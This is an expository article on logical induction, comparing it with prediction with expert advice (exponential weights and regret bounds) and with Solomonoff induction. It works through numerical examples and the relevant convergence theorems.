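# Logical induction compared with prediction with expert advice and Solomonoff induction

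## Combining forecasters, and uncertainty about logic

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities as proofs come in. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, which treats probabilities as prices in a market and draws on a large pool of betting strategies. In this it resembles two older ways of pooling forecasts. In prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning, a learner hears a panel of forecasters and tries to do nearly as well as the best of them. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff set out in 1964, mixes every computable predictor of a sequence into a single prediction, with more weight on the simpler ones.

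All of them share the following problem. Each day someone must give a probability for a yes-or-no question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, before the answer is known. Many advisers offer their own probabilities, but nobody knows beforehand which advisers are any good. A pooling method is a rule that combines the advice into one forecast, using each adviser's past record.

### Loss and regret

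In this literature, an expert is any rule that issues a forecast each round and whose forecasts the learner can see. Even a rule that always forecasts 0.5 is an expert. An outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a loss is the penalty for a forecast once the outcome is known. Squared loss is (forecast − outcome)². Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 if the answer is yes and 2.30 if it is no. Squared loss never exceeds 1, but log loss has no upper limit, and an expert that gives probability 0 to something that then happens has an infinite loss. Under either loss, forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting the probability they actually believe.

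Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a given expert over the same rounds. Often the comparison is with whichever expert turns out best, as in *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* (2018). Here are three rounds with two experts and a learner who simply averages them:

| Round | Outcome | Expert A | Expert B | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
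| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total squared loss | | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Total log loss | | 0.84 | 1.83 | 1.22 |

In squared loss, the learner's regret is 0.13 to expert A and −0.31 to expert B; in log loss, it is 0.38 and −0.61. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so log-loss regret also depends only on the probabilities given to the whole sequence. Expert A gave the sequence yes, no, yes a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432, and the learner gave it 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.294. The regret of 0.38 is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. A limit on log-loss regret therefore limits how many times more probability the expert gave the whole sequence than the learner did.

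Plain averaging fails over longer stretches. If A always forecasts 1, B always forecasts 0 and the answer is always yes, the average has a squared loss of 0.25 every day, and its regret to A grows without limit. Rules that shift weight towards experts with good records, such as exponential weights, avoid this. According to *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009), a single series of forecasts can keep the regret to each of N experts below ln(2N) in log loss and below half of that in squared loss. For a thousand experts the limits are 7.6 and 3.8, over any number of rounds and with no assumption about where the outcomes come from. These limits are relative to the experts' own losses, so if all thousand experts are poor, the learner may be poor too.

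### A limit on the total and a date

A regret bound limits the total excess loss, but it doesn't give a day by which the forecasts will be good. That requires a convergence rate, which is a computable bound on how long forecasts take to come within a given distance of their target. For a tolerance of 0.01, for example, a convergence rate gives a day after which every forecast is within 0.01 of its target.

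A bound on total regret does not limit how late an error can occur. Suppose the answer is yes every day. Expert A always forecasts 1, while expert B forecasts 1 before day K and 0 from day K onwards. The learner averages the forecasts of the experts who have not yet made a mistake. If K is 4, the learner forecasts 1, 1, 1, ½, 1, 1 and so on. Its total squared loss is ¼ and expert A's is zero, so the regret stays at ¼. If K is one million, the regret is still ¼, but the error falls on the millionth day. A cleverer rule would not make the error come sooner, because the two experts have identical records before day K, and on day K any forecast is at least ½ away from one of the two possible answers.

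A bounded total limits how many days can have a large error. If the squared errors never add up to more than 4, at most 400 days can have an error of 0.1 or more. The bound also means that the errors shrink towards zero in the long run, though the last of those large errors may come at any time.

Many regret bounds are weaker than this, because they grow with the number of rounds. A learner that is completely wrong on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number, and perfect on all other days, makes 100 errors in 10,000 days and 1,000 in a million. Its average error per day falls to zero, but the errors never stop. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, made the same criticism of regret in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. They pointed out that regret does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones, and that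 a method with the best possible regret could still give infinitely many patients the worst treatment. They proposed limiting the number of mistakes of every size at once.

Even this stricter standard does not limit when mistakes occur. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that a method satisfying it may still make a very bad choice at some late but finite round. Their own standard caps the error in each round at a level that shrinks with time. They proved that a near-optimal cap of this kind implies near-optimal totals, but not the reverse, since a well-known family of algorithms comes close to the optimum on the count of mistakes and cannot do so round by round. Other algorithms do achieve a cap of roughly 1/√t in round t, with high probability. They work where each option's rewards come from one fixed distribution,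 so that early rounds carry information about late ones, which is not guaranteed in the adviser problem because its outcomes are unrestricted.

### A distant digit of π

We can find out whether it will rain tomorrow by waiting, but the answers to some other questions are fixed by computation alone, such as whether the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), the record calculation reached only 314 trillion digits (about 3 × 10^14) after nearly 110 days on a single server. The 10^100th digit is not random, but anyone betting on whether it is a 7 still needs a probability, and without a shortcut for predicting such digits, the sensible figure is 10%.

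Under logical uncertainty, a reasoner may know everything that determines an answer but lack the time to work it out. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish this from uncertainty about facts one hasn't observed, using the example of a computer whose program one knows. One might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss nobody saw, which no amount of thought will reveal. But if the uncertainty is about whether some late digit of π, computed by the program, is odd or even, thinking harder does help. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) proposes that good probabilities for such cases should approach p when the truth values in a simple sequence of sentences look just like tosses of a coin with bias p.

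Ordinary probability theory does not allow the 10%. In the formulation that Dogramaci (2018) uses, its axioms give every logical truth probability 1, and a short argument extends this to the digits of π. Let φ be the claim that the digit is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, since arithmetic proves both. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. So φ must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1. If φ is false, the same reasoning gives its negation probability 1. The theory therefore permits only 0 or 1 for φ, and a person who wants to obey it has to compute the digit before assigning a probability.

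The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that this is absurd when the computation costs more than the prize, and in 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that the difficulty concerns logical consequence in general. Hacking proposed, and Dogramaci has revived, the idea of requiring people to respect a logical fact only once they know that it is one. This removes the absurd demand, but it does not favor a probability of 10% over 60% for a digit nobody has computed, and that choice is the harder part of the problem.

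Requiring good behaviour only in the long run does not solve the problem either. One can design a program whose probabilities eventually become logically consistent, but *Inductive Coherence* (2016) notes that it might give a reasonable probability to a claim about a computation only after running the computation, which defeats the purpose. A reasoner also cannot finish the logic first and assign probabilities afterwards. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) cites Gödel's theorem that a sufficiently rich logical system leaves some sentences undecided and has no computable extension that decides them all. Any computable set of beliefs about logic is therefore incomplete, but we can still require the beliefs to be good relative to the effort available.

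### The logical induction criterion

In the classical defence of the probability axioms, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone whose betting odds violate the axioms will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for logical questions, because a bookmaker can guarantee a win by computing one digit of π that the other person has not. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limit the bookmaker's computing time.

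In logical induction, a reasoner publishes a price each day for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents expresses a probability of 10%. A computable procedure called a deductive process runs alongside this market and adds a finite batch of proved sentences to a list each day. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

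A trader is a strategy that buys and sells shares in sentences each day, in amounts that depend continuously on the market prices. Continuity matters because some sentences are about the market itself. For example, a sentence can be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought shares in it below 50 cents and sold them at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. If the trader's order instead shrank continuously to zero as the price rose, then switched from buying to selling, there would be a price at which it didn't trade.

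While sentences in a trader's portfolio remain undecided, its plausible net worths are the values of its holdings under each assignment of true and false that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. Suppose a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The net outlay is $2.47. Once the deductive process has published "1 + 1 = 2", the four shares are worth $4 and the three sold shares cost the trader nothing. The trader's net worth is then $0.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false, and both values remain plausible until the process settles the conjecture.

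A trader exploits a market if the trader's plausible net worth is bounded below but not above. For example, a market might price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, while a trader buys one share a day and a deductive process publishes the sentence on day 10. On day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that might still be worthless, because the sentence has not yet been proved. From day 10 every share is worth $1 in every remaining assignment, so the trader's net worth is $5 that day and $500 by day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because the lowest plausible net worth is −$4.50 and there is no highest. Without the lower bound, a trader could qualify merely by accumulating shares in an undecided sentence, despite risking unlimited losses in one assignment for unlimited gains in another.

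A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing an algorithm, LIA, that sets each day's prices against a weighted pool of traders.

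The 10% for distant digits follows from this criterion. If the market kept returning to a price of 20 cents for sentences of the form "this distant digit is a 7", and one in ten of them were true, a trader could sell them at an average profit of 10 cents a share, waiting for the deductive process to settle old bets before placing many new ones. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, provided no efficient method picks out the sevens. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, lists twelve things one might want from a logically uncertain reasoner and reports that two of them, computability and resistance to efficient traders, are enough to yield the other ten.

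These results concern what happens eventually. For example, if an efficient program lists one theorem for each day, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even when its proof will not appear until much later. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as learning "in a timely manner", a phrase that can lead readers to confuse totals with dates. Their definition requires that for every tolerance there be some day N after which the forecasts stay within it, but it puts no limit on how large N may be.

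Logical induction still closely resembles the adviser problem. An efficient forecaster with opinions about logical sentences can act as a trader, buying when the price is below its forecast and selling when the price is above it. If no efficient trader can exploit the market, its prices in some sense reflect what every such forecaster knows. Traders can also contribute without forecasting anything. Someone who buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten shares of another at 30 cents pays $5. Once the deductive process has published that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10. The pool of traders is therefore broader than a panel of experts, and theorems about experts do not automatically apply to it. Exploitation also depends only on whether a trader's profit is bounded, whereas the regret bounds above give a specific figure such as ln(2N). If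 a logical inductor pools all efficient forecasters, does it inherit the guarantees of the other pooling methods?

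## Exponential weights over a pool of experts

Exponential weights, a rule that computer scientists developed around 1990, provides the most precise guarantees for pooling forecasts. The learner gives every expert a starting weight, and each round it forecasts with the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. After seeing the outcome, it multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss). The learning rate η (eta) is a positive number that determines how quickly a bad record reduces an expert's influence.

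Here are four rounds with three experts, using squared loss and η = 2. Expert A is good, B always forecasts 0.5 and C is usually wrong.

| Round | Forecasts of A, B, C | Weights of A, B, C | Total weight | Learner's forecast | Outcome | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.98, 0.61, 0.20 | 1.78 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.13 |
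| 3 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.90, 0.37, 0.07 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.84, 0.22, 0.01 | 1.07 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.04 |

In round 1, A has a loss of 0.01 and keeps 98% of its weight, while C has a loss of 0.81 and keeps only 20%. By the end, A holds 85% of the total weight. The experts' total losses are 0.10, 1.00 and 2.75. The learner's total loss is 0.52, so its regret relative to A is 0.42. An equal-weight average of the three experts' predictions would have had a total loss of 0.97.

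With η = ½ the learner would have shifted weight more slowly, and A would have ended with only 53% of it. A very high η is also risky, because the learner then does little more than copy the current leader. Suppose one expert always forecasts 1, another always forecasts 0, and a learner copies whichever has the better record, choosing the first when they are tied. If the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, the learner is wrong every time, while each expert is wrong only half the time. After 10,000 rounds the learner's regret is 5,000. Exponential weights with a suitable η would keep it below 59.

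### Following the total weight

*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) introduces the proof with a simpler problem. Suppose that 100 experts answer only yes or no, and that one of them never makes a mistake. The learner follows the majority of the experts who have been right every time so far. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of those experts are wrong too and drop out. The expert who never makes a mistake always remains, but halving 100 seven times would leave less than one, so the learner makes at most six mistakes.

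The general proof replaces the number of surviving experts with the total weight. Each of the N experts starts with a weight of 1, so the total starts at N. The learner's total loss over T rounds is L, and expert i's is Lᵢ.

After T rounds, expert i has a weight of exp(−ηLᵢ). No weight is negative, so the total must be at least this large:

total weight ≥ exp(−ηLᵢ)

To limit the total from above, consider a single round. The total shrinks by a factor equal to the weighted average of exp(−η × loss) over the experts. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 and their weighted average is m, an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding limits this factor to exp(−ηm + η²/8). The learner's own loss is at most m, provided that the loss is convex, meaning that an average of several forecasts never loses more than those forecasts lose on average. Squared loss is convex: if the outcome is 1, forecasts of 1 and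 0 lose ½ on average, but a forecast of ½ loses only ¼. We can therefore replace m with the learner's loss, and multiplying the factors for all T rounds gives

total weight ≤ N × exp(−ηL + η²T/8)

In the example above, the total weight after round 4 is 0.96, which lies between the lower limit of 0.82 and the upper limit of 7.9. Combining the two limits, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives the regret bound:

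L − Lᵢ ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A small η makes the first term large, because the learner is slow to abandon bad experts, while a large η makes the second term large, because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which limits the regret to √((T/2) ln N). For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.06 and the regret is at most 152, or 0.015 per round. A million experts over the same number of rounds would raise the limit only to 263.

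This choice of η requires knowing T in advance. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that when T is unknown, a learner can set η to √(8 ln N / t) in round t, which roughly doubles the bound, to 304 in this example. They also show that a learner can guarantee lower regret when the best expert's total loss is known in advance to be small. If that loss is 100, the right η limits the regret to 35.

For some losses, such as absolute loss (the distance between forecast and outcome), no method can improve on the regret bound √((T/2) ln N) when N and T are large. If the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, every learner has an expected loss of ½ per round. If the N experts also guess at random, the best of them will beat that average by about √((T/2) ln N) in total over T rounds.

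### What the proof requires

The proof requires every expert to forecast in every round and every outcome to arrive before the next forecast, so experts that sometimes abstain and outcomes that arrive late need separate treatment. The learner must also be able to obtain all N forecasts, which may take a lot of computation if the experts are programs it must run itself. It must be allowed to average the forecasts, because a learner that has to answer yes or no can be wrong every time, as in the example of copying the leader.

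The proof does not assume any randomness. It averages over experts, using the learner's weights, and never uses outcome probabilities. The bound holds even if an opponent who knows the learner's method chooses each outcome to do the most damage.

However, it compares the learner with the experts only on the outcomes that actually occurred. This matters when the learner's choices affect what happens next. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) gives an extreme example in which one expert always prays and another always curses. Praying has no loss, but a single curse sends the learner to hell, where every choice has the maximum loss from then on. The praying expert then has the maximum loss too, so the learner's regret to it stays small, even though a learner who had always prayed would have had no loss.

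### Losses whose bound does not grow

With log loss and η = 1, exponential weights is the same as Bayesian updating. The factor exp(−loss) is the probability that an expert gave to the outcome, so multiplying each weight by it is Bayes' rule, with the starting weights as prior probabilities.

If the starting weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, the probability the learner gives a whole sequence is the weighted average of the probabilities the experts give it. No term in this average is negative, so the learner's probability is at least wᵢ times expert i's. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's regret to expert i is at most ln(1/wᵢ). In the earlier example of two experts and the sequence yes, no, yes, expert A gave the sequence a probability of 0.432 and B gave it 0.160. With weights of ½ each, the learner gives it 0.296. Its regret to A is 0.38, within the limit of ln 2, or 0.69. Solomonoff's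 mixture is the same weighted average with all computable predictors as the experts.

The bound does not contain T because this case does not need the correction η²/8 that the general proof adds every round. The same is true of any exp-concave loss, meaning one for which exp(−η × loss) is a concave function of the forecast. A concave function's value at an average forecast is at least the average of its values at the separate forecasts. Each round therefore multiplies the total weight by at most exp(−η × the learner's loss), so the regret is at most (1/η) ln(1/wᵢ).

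For squared loss, exp(−η × loss) is concave as long as the squared error never exceeds 1/(2η). Squared errors between 0 and 1 satisfy this when η = ½, so the regret is at most 2 ln(1/wᵢ). Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, give η = ¼ for the Brier loss. This agrees with the ½ here because their Brier loss adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which makes it twice as large.

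Vladimir Vovk showed how to use a higher η for squared loss. His rule chooses a forecast whose loss, under either outcome, is at most −(1/η) times the logarithm of the weighted average of exp(−η × loss) over the experts. If such a forecast always exists, the loss is mixable for that η, and the regret is again at most (1/η) ln(1/wᵢ). Squared loss is mixable for η = 2, but the weighted average of the experts' forecasts does not always meet the limit on loss. Suppose an expert with three quarters of the weight forecasts 1 and another, with the remaining quarter, forecasts 0. If the outcome is 0, the limit is 0.523. The weighted average forecast, 0.75, has a loss of 0.563, which exceeds the limit. A forecast of 0.70 has a loss of 0.49, and it also stays within the limit if the outcome is 1.

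For equal starting weights, the bounds compare as follows:

| Loss | Forecast | Regret at most | With N = 100 and T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any convex loss between 0 and 1 | Weighted average, η = √(8 ln N / T) | √((T/2) ln N) | 152 |
| Squared loss | Weighted average, η = ½ | 2 ln N | 9.2 |
| Squared loss | Vovk's rule, η = 2 | ½ ln N | 2.3 |
| Log loss | Weighted average, η = 1 | ln N | 4.6 |

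Absolute loss is not mixable for any η, which is consistent with the coin-tossing argument. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also prove that for every loss, apart from trivial cases, the worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to ln N, so the last three bounds have the best possible form.

### Infinitely many experts

An infinite list of experts cannot have equal starting weights, because equal positive weights would add to infinity. But the weights can shrink along the list, as in ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that for exp-concave losses the same proof works without change, and the regret to expert i is still at most (1/η) ln(1/wᵢ). With these halving weights and squared loss, this bound is 14 for the tenth expert and 1,386 for the thousandth.

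The learner's total loss is therefore at most any expert's total loss plus a fixed penalty that depends on that expert's place on the list. Suppose expert 3 loses 0.05 per round and expert 50 loses 0.01. For roughly the first 1,600 rounds, expert 3 gives the better guarantee because its penalty is only 4, compared with 69 for expert 50. After that, expert 50 gives the better guarantee because its lower loss makes up for its larger penalty.

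Weights that add up to 1 must approach zero along an infinite list, so the penalties have no upper limit. Other weights can make the penalties grow more slowly, but for some infinite pools no method can give a single bound that covers every expert. Consider a pool that contains, for every finite string of outcomes, an expert that forecasts exactly that string and then forecasts 0 forever. Each round, an opponent can choose an outcome to which the learner gave a probability of ½ or less. The learner then loses at least ¼ per round, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds, while the expert with the matching string loses nothing. This doesn't contradict the bound for each expert, because the matching expert changes as the number of rounds grows.

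*When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) gives a simpler example in which the total number of mistakes is finite but has no limit known in advance. The learner must say whether each number it receives has reached an unknown whole-number threshold. It can answer no until its first mistake, at some number x. Only x possible thresholds then remain, and by following the majority of them it makes at most log₂ x further mistakes. This limit depends on x, which can be arbitrarily large.

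### Schurz's justification of induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used these bounds to answer David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that past success cannot justify predicting the future from the past, because that justification is itself a prediction from the past. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz 2024) proposes a justification in two steps. The first step is mathematical and shows that meta-induction, which weights prediction methods by their track records, is an optimal way to predict. The second is the empirical claim that object-induction, meaning ordinary induction about events, has had the best record so far, so meta-induction favours it. According to *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction* (Ortner 2022), Schurz's preferred form of meta-induction is exponential weights.

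These bounds are attractive for this purpose because they assume nothing about the outcomes, and assuming that nature is regular would beg Hume's question. Sterkenburg argues in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that the argument "goes a long way", but that at best it justifies following object-induction for now. If another method began to do much better, the weights would move to it. Henderson (2023) concludes in *Crossing Levels* that meta-induction has not yet solved the problem.

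Sterkenburg also explains why the argument needs finite-time bounds. A method could make any predictions for the first million rounds, then switch to exponential weights, and its average regret would still fall to zero. If good behaviour in the limit were enough to justify a method's predictions, any prediction today would be justified.

The size of the pool matters because optimality is always relative to the methods in it. For a finite pool, equal weights give the same bound relative to every method. Unequal weights give a weaker guarantee relative to some methods, and one of these may turn out to be the best. Sterkenburg notes that science and its proposed rivals form a finite pool, which would answer Eckhart Arnold's objection that optimal methods do not generally exist for infinite pools. However, people can always propose new methods. In a sequel subtitled *The Pool of Strategies*,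 Sterkenburg (2019) argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that can deal with an expanding pool. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, still lists infinite and expanding pools among the objections.

Exponential weights has serious difficulty when new experts can keep joining the pool. A learner can reserve some starting weight for methods that nobody has proposed yet, but if there is no limit to how many may arrive, the reserved weights must shrink towards zero. The guarantees are then much weaker relative to some newcomers than relative to the original methods, however good those newcomers are.

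### All computable strategies as the pool

Another response is to include every computable strategy from the start. Poland and Hutter treat each program for a fixed universal computer as an expert and give it a starting weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits. They prove that, with probability 1, their learner's average loss is eventually no worse than that of any computable strategy. The probability comes from the learner's own random choices, since they do not assume that the outcomes are random.

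Their method is related to exponential weights but addresses a harder problem, in which the learner follows one expert at a time and sees only that expert's loss. In most rounds it adds a length penalty to each program's estimated past loss, subtracts a random amount and follows the program with the lowest result. In the other rounds it tries a random program. It gives the chosen program control for longer and longer periods, so that the benefits of strategies such as cooperating with a partner who returns favours have time to appear.

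Only finitely many programs are active at any time, and longer ones join later. With the settings in Poland and Hutter's main result, a program of 500 bits joins in round 2^8,000. Even after that, the upper bound on average excess loss falls only as T^(−1/10), where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Poland and Hutter say that the bounds seem irrelevant in practice except for small pools.

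Much of this regret comes from seeing only one expert's loss per round. If the learner could see every program's forecast, exponential weights would limit its regret relative to a 500-bit program to at most 347 in log loss and 693 in squared loss. But some programs run forever without producing a forecast, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. Poland and Hutter make their learner computable by stopping each program after a set number of steps, such as 2^t in round t. The guarantee then covers only programs that finish within the limit.

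## Solomonoff's mixture of all computable predictors

Solomonoff's mixture sets no limit on running time. It covers every computable predictor, and the price is that no program can compute it.

The mixture predicts a sequence of bits, each 0 or 1. If ν (nu) is a predictor and x is a string of bits, ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to the sequence beginning with x. The predictor's forecast that the next bit will be 1 is ν(x1)/ν(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. Solomonoff's prior, in the rigorous form that Leonid Levin gave it around 1970, is a weighted sum over all predictors:

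M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν to a chosen universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. A predictor with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and each further bit halves the weight. No program in the machine's language is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight at 1 or less. If someone writes bits by tossing a coin, the chance that the bits begin with a given program of K bits is 2^(−K). The bits cannot begin with two different programs, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer, so these chances add up to at most 1.

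Here is a mixture of four predictors: a fair coin, "all ones", "all zeros" and "alternating" (1, 0, 1, 0 and so on). Their descriptions are 0, 10, 110 and 111, so their weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. The actual sequence alternates.

| Round | Bit | Mixture's probability for that bit | Mixture's probability for the whole sequence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.250 |
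| 3 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.156 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.944 | 0.133 |

The mixture predicts badly in round 2 because "all ones" still has twice the weight of "alternating". After that, only the coin and "alternating" remain, and the coin's contribution halves every round. The last column never falls below ⅛, the starting weight of "alternating".

### Programs that stop printing

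M is a semimeasure, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), whereas ordinary probabilities would add up to exactly M(x). If M(x) is 0.10, M(x0) is 0.06 and M(x1) is 0.03, the missing 0.01 belongs to programs that print x and then nothing more, some of which may run forever. No general procedure can identify all such programs, so the mixture includes them. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that some probability is missing after every string. Solomonoff (2003) rescales the forecasts M(x0)/M(x) and M(x1)/M(x) in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* so that they add up to 1, which in this example turns 0.6 and 0.3 into ⅔ and ⅓.

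M is lower semicomputable. By running more and more programs for longer and longer, a computer can produce estimates that rise towards M(x), but nobody can tell how close they are.

The same prior has a second definition, which does not mention predictors. M(x) is the chance that a universal machine's output begins with x when its program is made of random coin tosses. Each program that prints anything consists of a code for some simpler machine, followed by input for that machine. Grouping programs by their opening code therefore turns this chance into a weighted sum over machines, and each machine with random input acts as one predictor. Wood and colleagues proved that the two definitions give exactly the same class of priors.

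### Dominance as a regret bound

M(x) is at least as large as any single term in its sum:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

The constant 2^(−K(ν)) is the same for every string x, so M dominates ν. Taking logarithms, as with exponential weights, limits M's regret to ν in log loss:

−ln M(x) − (−ln ν(x)) ≤ K(ν) ln 2

This is the earlier bound ln(1/wᵢ) with a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)), and it holds on every sequence. Suppose a predictor with a 20-bit description assigns probability 0.9 to each bit that actually occurs in a 1,000-bit sequence. Its total log loss is 105.4, and M's is at most 119.2.

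Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* illustrates dominance with an exact copy of the reader guessing the next bit of a string. If a program can simulate the reader, the mixture contains the copy, and M's total loss exceeds the copy's by at most a constant. If the copy took 10^15 bits to describe, the constant would be about 7 × 10^14, and a forecaster who always gave a probability of ½ would need 10^15 rounds to lose that much. The bound is therefore not very informative about a predictor until the sequence is longer than the predictor's description.

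Because the bound assumes nothing about the source, it is useful even when the source is not computable. For example, a coin might have a bias that no program can calculate. Laplace's rule, which forecasts a 1 with probability (ones so far + 1)/(rounds so far + 2), is a short program that learns the bias from the tosses, and M's loss exceeds the rule's by at most a small constant. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, lists good performance in non-computable environments among the method's strengths.

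### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

If the bits come from a computable source μ (mu), the regret bound also limits how far M's forecasts can be from the true probabilities. Solomonoff proved this in 1978. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives a proof that compares the squared error in each round with the expected log loss.

Suppose that in some round the true probability of a 1 is p and M's forecast is q. M's log loss in that round then exceeds μ's by an expected amount of

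D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is always at least 2(p − q)². Both are zero when q equals p. As q moves away from p, D changes at the rate (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), while 2(p − q)² changes at the rate 4(q − p). Since q(1 − q) is never more than ¼, D grows at least as fast. For example, when p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, D is 0.116 and 2(p − q)² is 0.08. If some of M's probability is missing, its forecast for a 0 is below 1 − q, which only increases its expected loss.

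Adding up these expected amounts over all rounds gives M's expected total regret to μ, which dominance limits to K(μ) ln 2. The squared errors add up to at most half of that:

expected total of (p − q)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) states the theorem with this constant. For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the total over all time is at most about 347. In the four-predictor example, "alternating" has a 3-bit description, so the limit is 1.04. The total after six rounds is 0.60.

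When the source is deterministic, a similar bound holds for the errors themselves, without squaring. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that the errors 1 − q, where q is now M's probability for the actual bit, sum to at most K(μ) ln 2. This follows from the regret bound because 1 − q ≤ −ln q.

Vitányi and Li describe a decimal sequence in which the digits of π alternate with random digits. The probability M assigns approaches 1/10 for each possible digit at the random positions and 1 for the correct digit at the π positions. M has no limit on computing time, so the extra computation needed for later digits of π doesn't affect its forecasts. The theorem assumes that the random digits come from a computable source. If they don't, M can miss a regularity that affects only some of the bits.

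### Late errors on a simple sequence

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) claim in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that, for a computable sequence without randomness, the error is below 1/n in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, where n is the number of bits seen. The exceptions can come arbitrarily late, so Solomonoff was slightly too strong in concluding from the finite total that the errors in individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n.

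They occur even when every bit is 1. For each n, the mixture includes a predictor that forecasts n ones followed by a zero. Its description is only slightly longer than the shortest description of n, so by dominance M's probability for a zero after n ones is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)). One million has a shorter description than 982,093, so, as Rathmanner and Hutter note, M gives a zero a higher probability after a million ones than after 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny.

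It follows that M has no computable convergence rate on this sequence, even though its total error has an explicit bound. Suppose a program could calculate, for every k, a round N from which M's probability for a zero stays below 2^(−k). That program and the number k would together describe N. Describing k takes at most about 2 log₂ k bits, so M's probability for a zero after N ones would be at least some constant divided by k². For large k, this is greater than 2^(−k), so no such program exists.

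The data M has already seen can still reduce the bound on its future errors. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of an image that takes a million bits to describe and repeats forever. Before M sees the first bit, the regret bound is about 693,000. Once the image has appeared in full, a short instruction to repeat it describes the rest of the sequence, and the bound on the expected remaining error falls to a small number. If the future is unlike the past, the earlier bits help little in describing it, and the bound stays high.

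### Why no computable predictor is universal

For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it does no better than random guessing. In each round, the next bit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability of ½ or less, and 0 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives the correct bit a probability above ½, so its log loss is at least ln 2 and its squared loss is at least ¼ in every round. But this rule is a program for the sequence, so another computable predictor forecasts every bit perfectly, and the first predictor's regret relative to it grows without limit.

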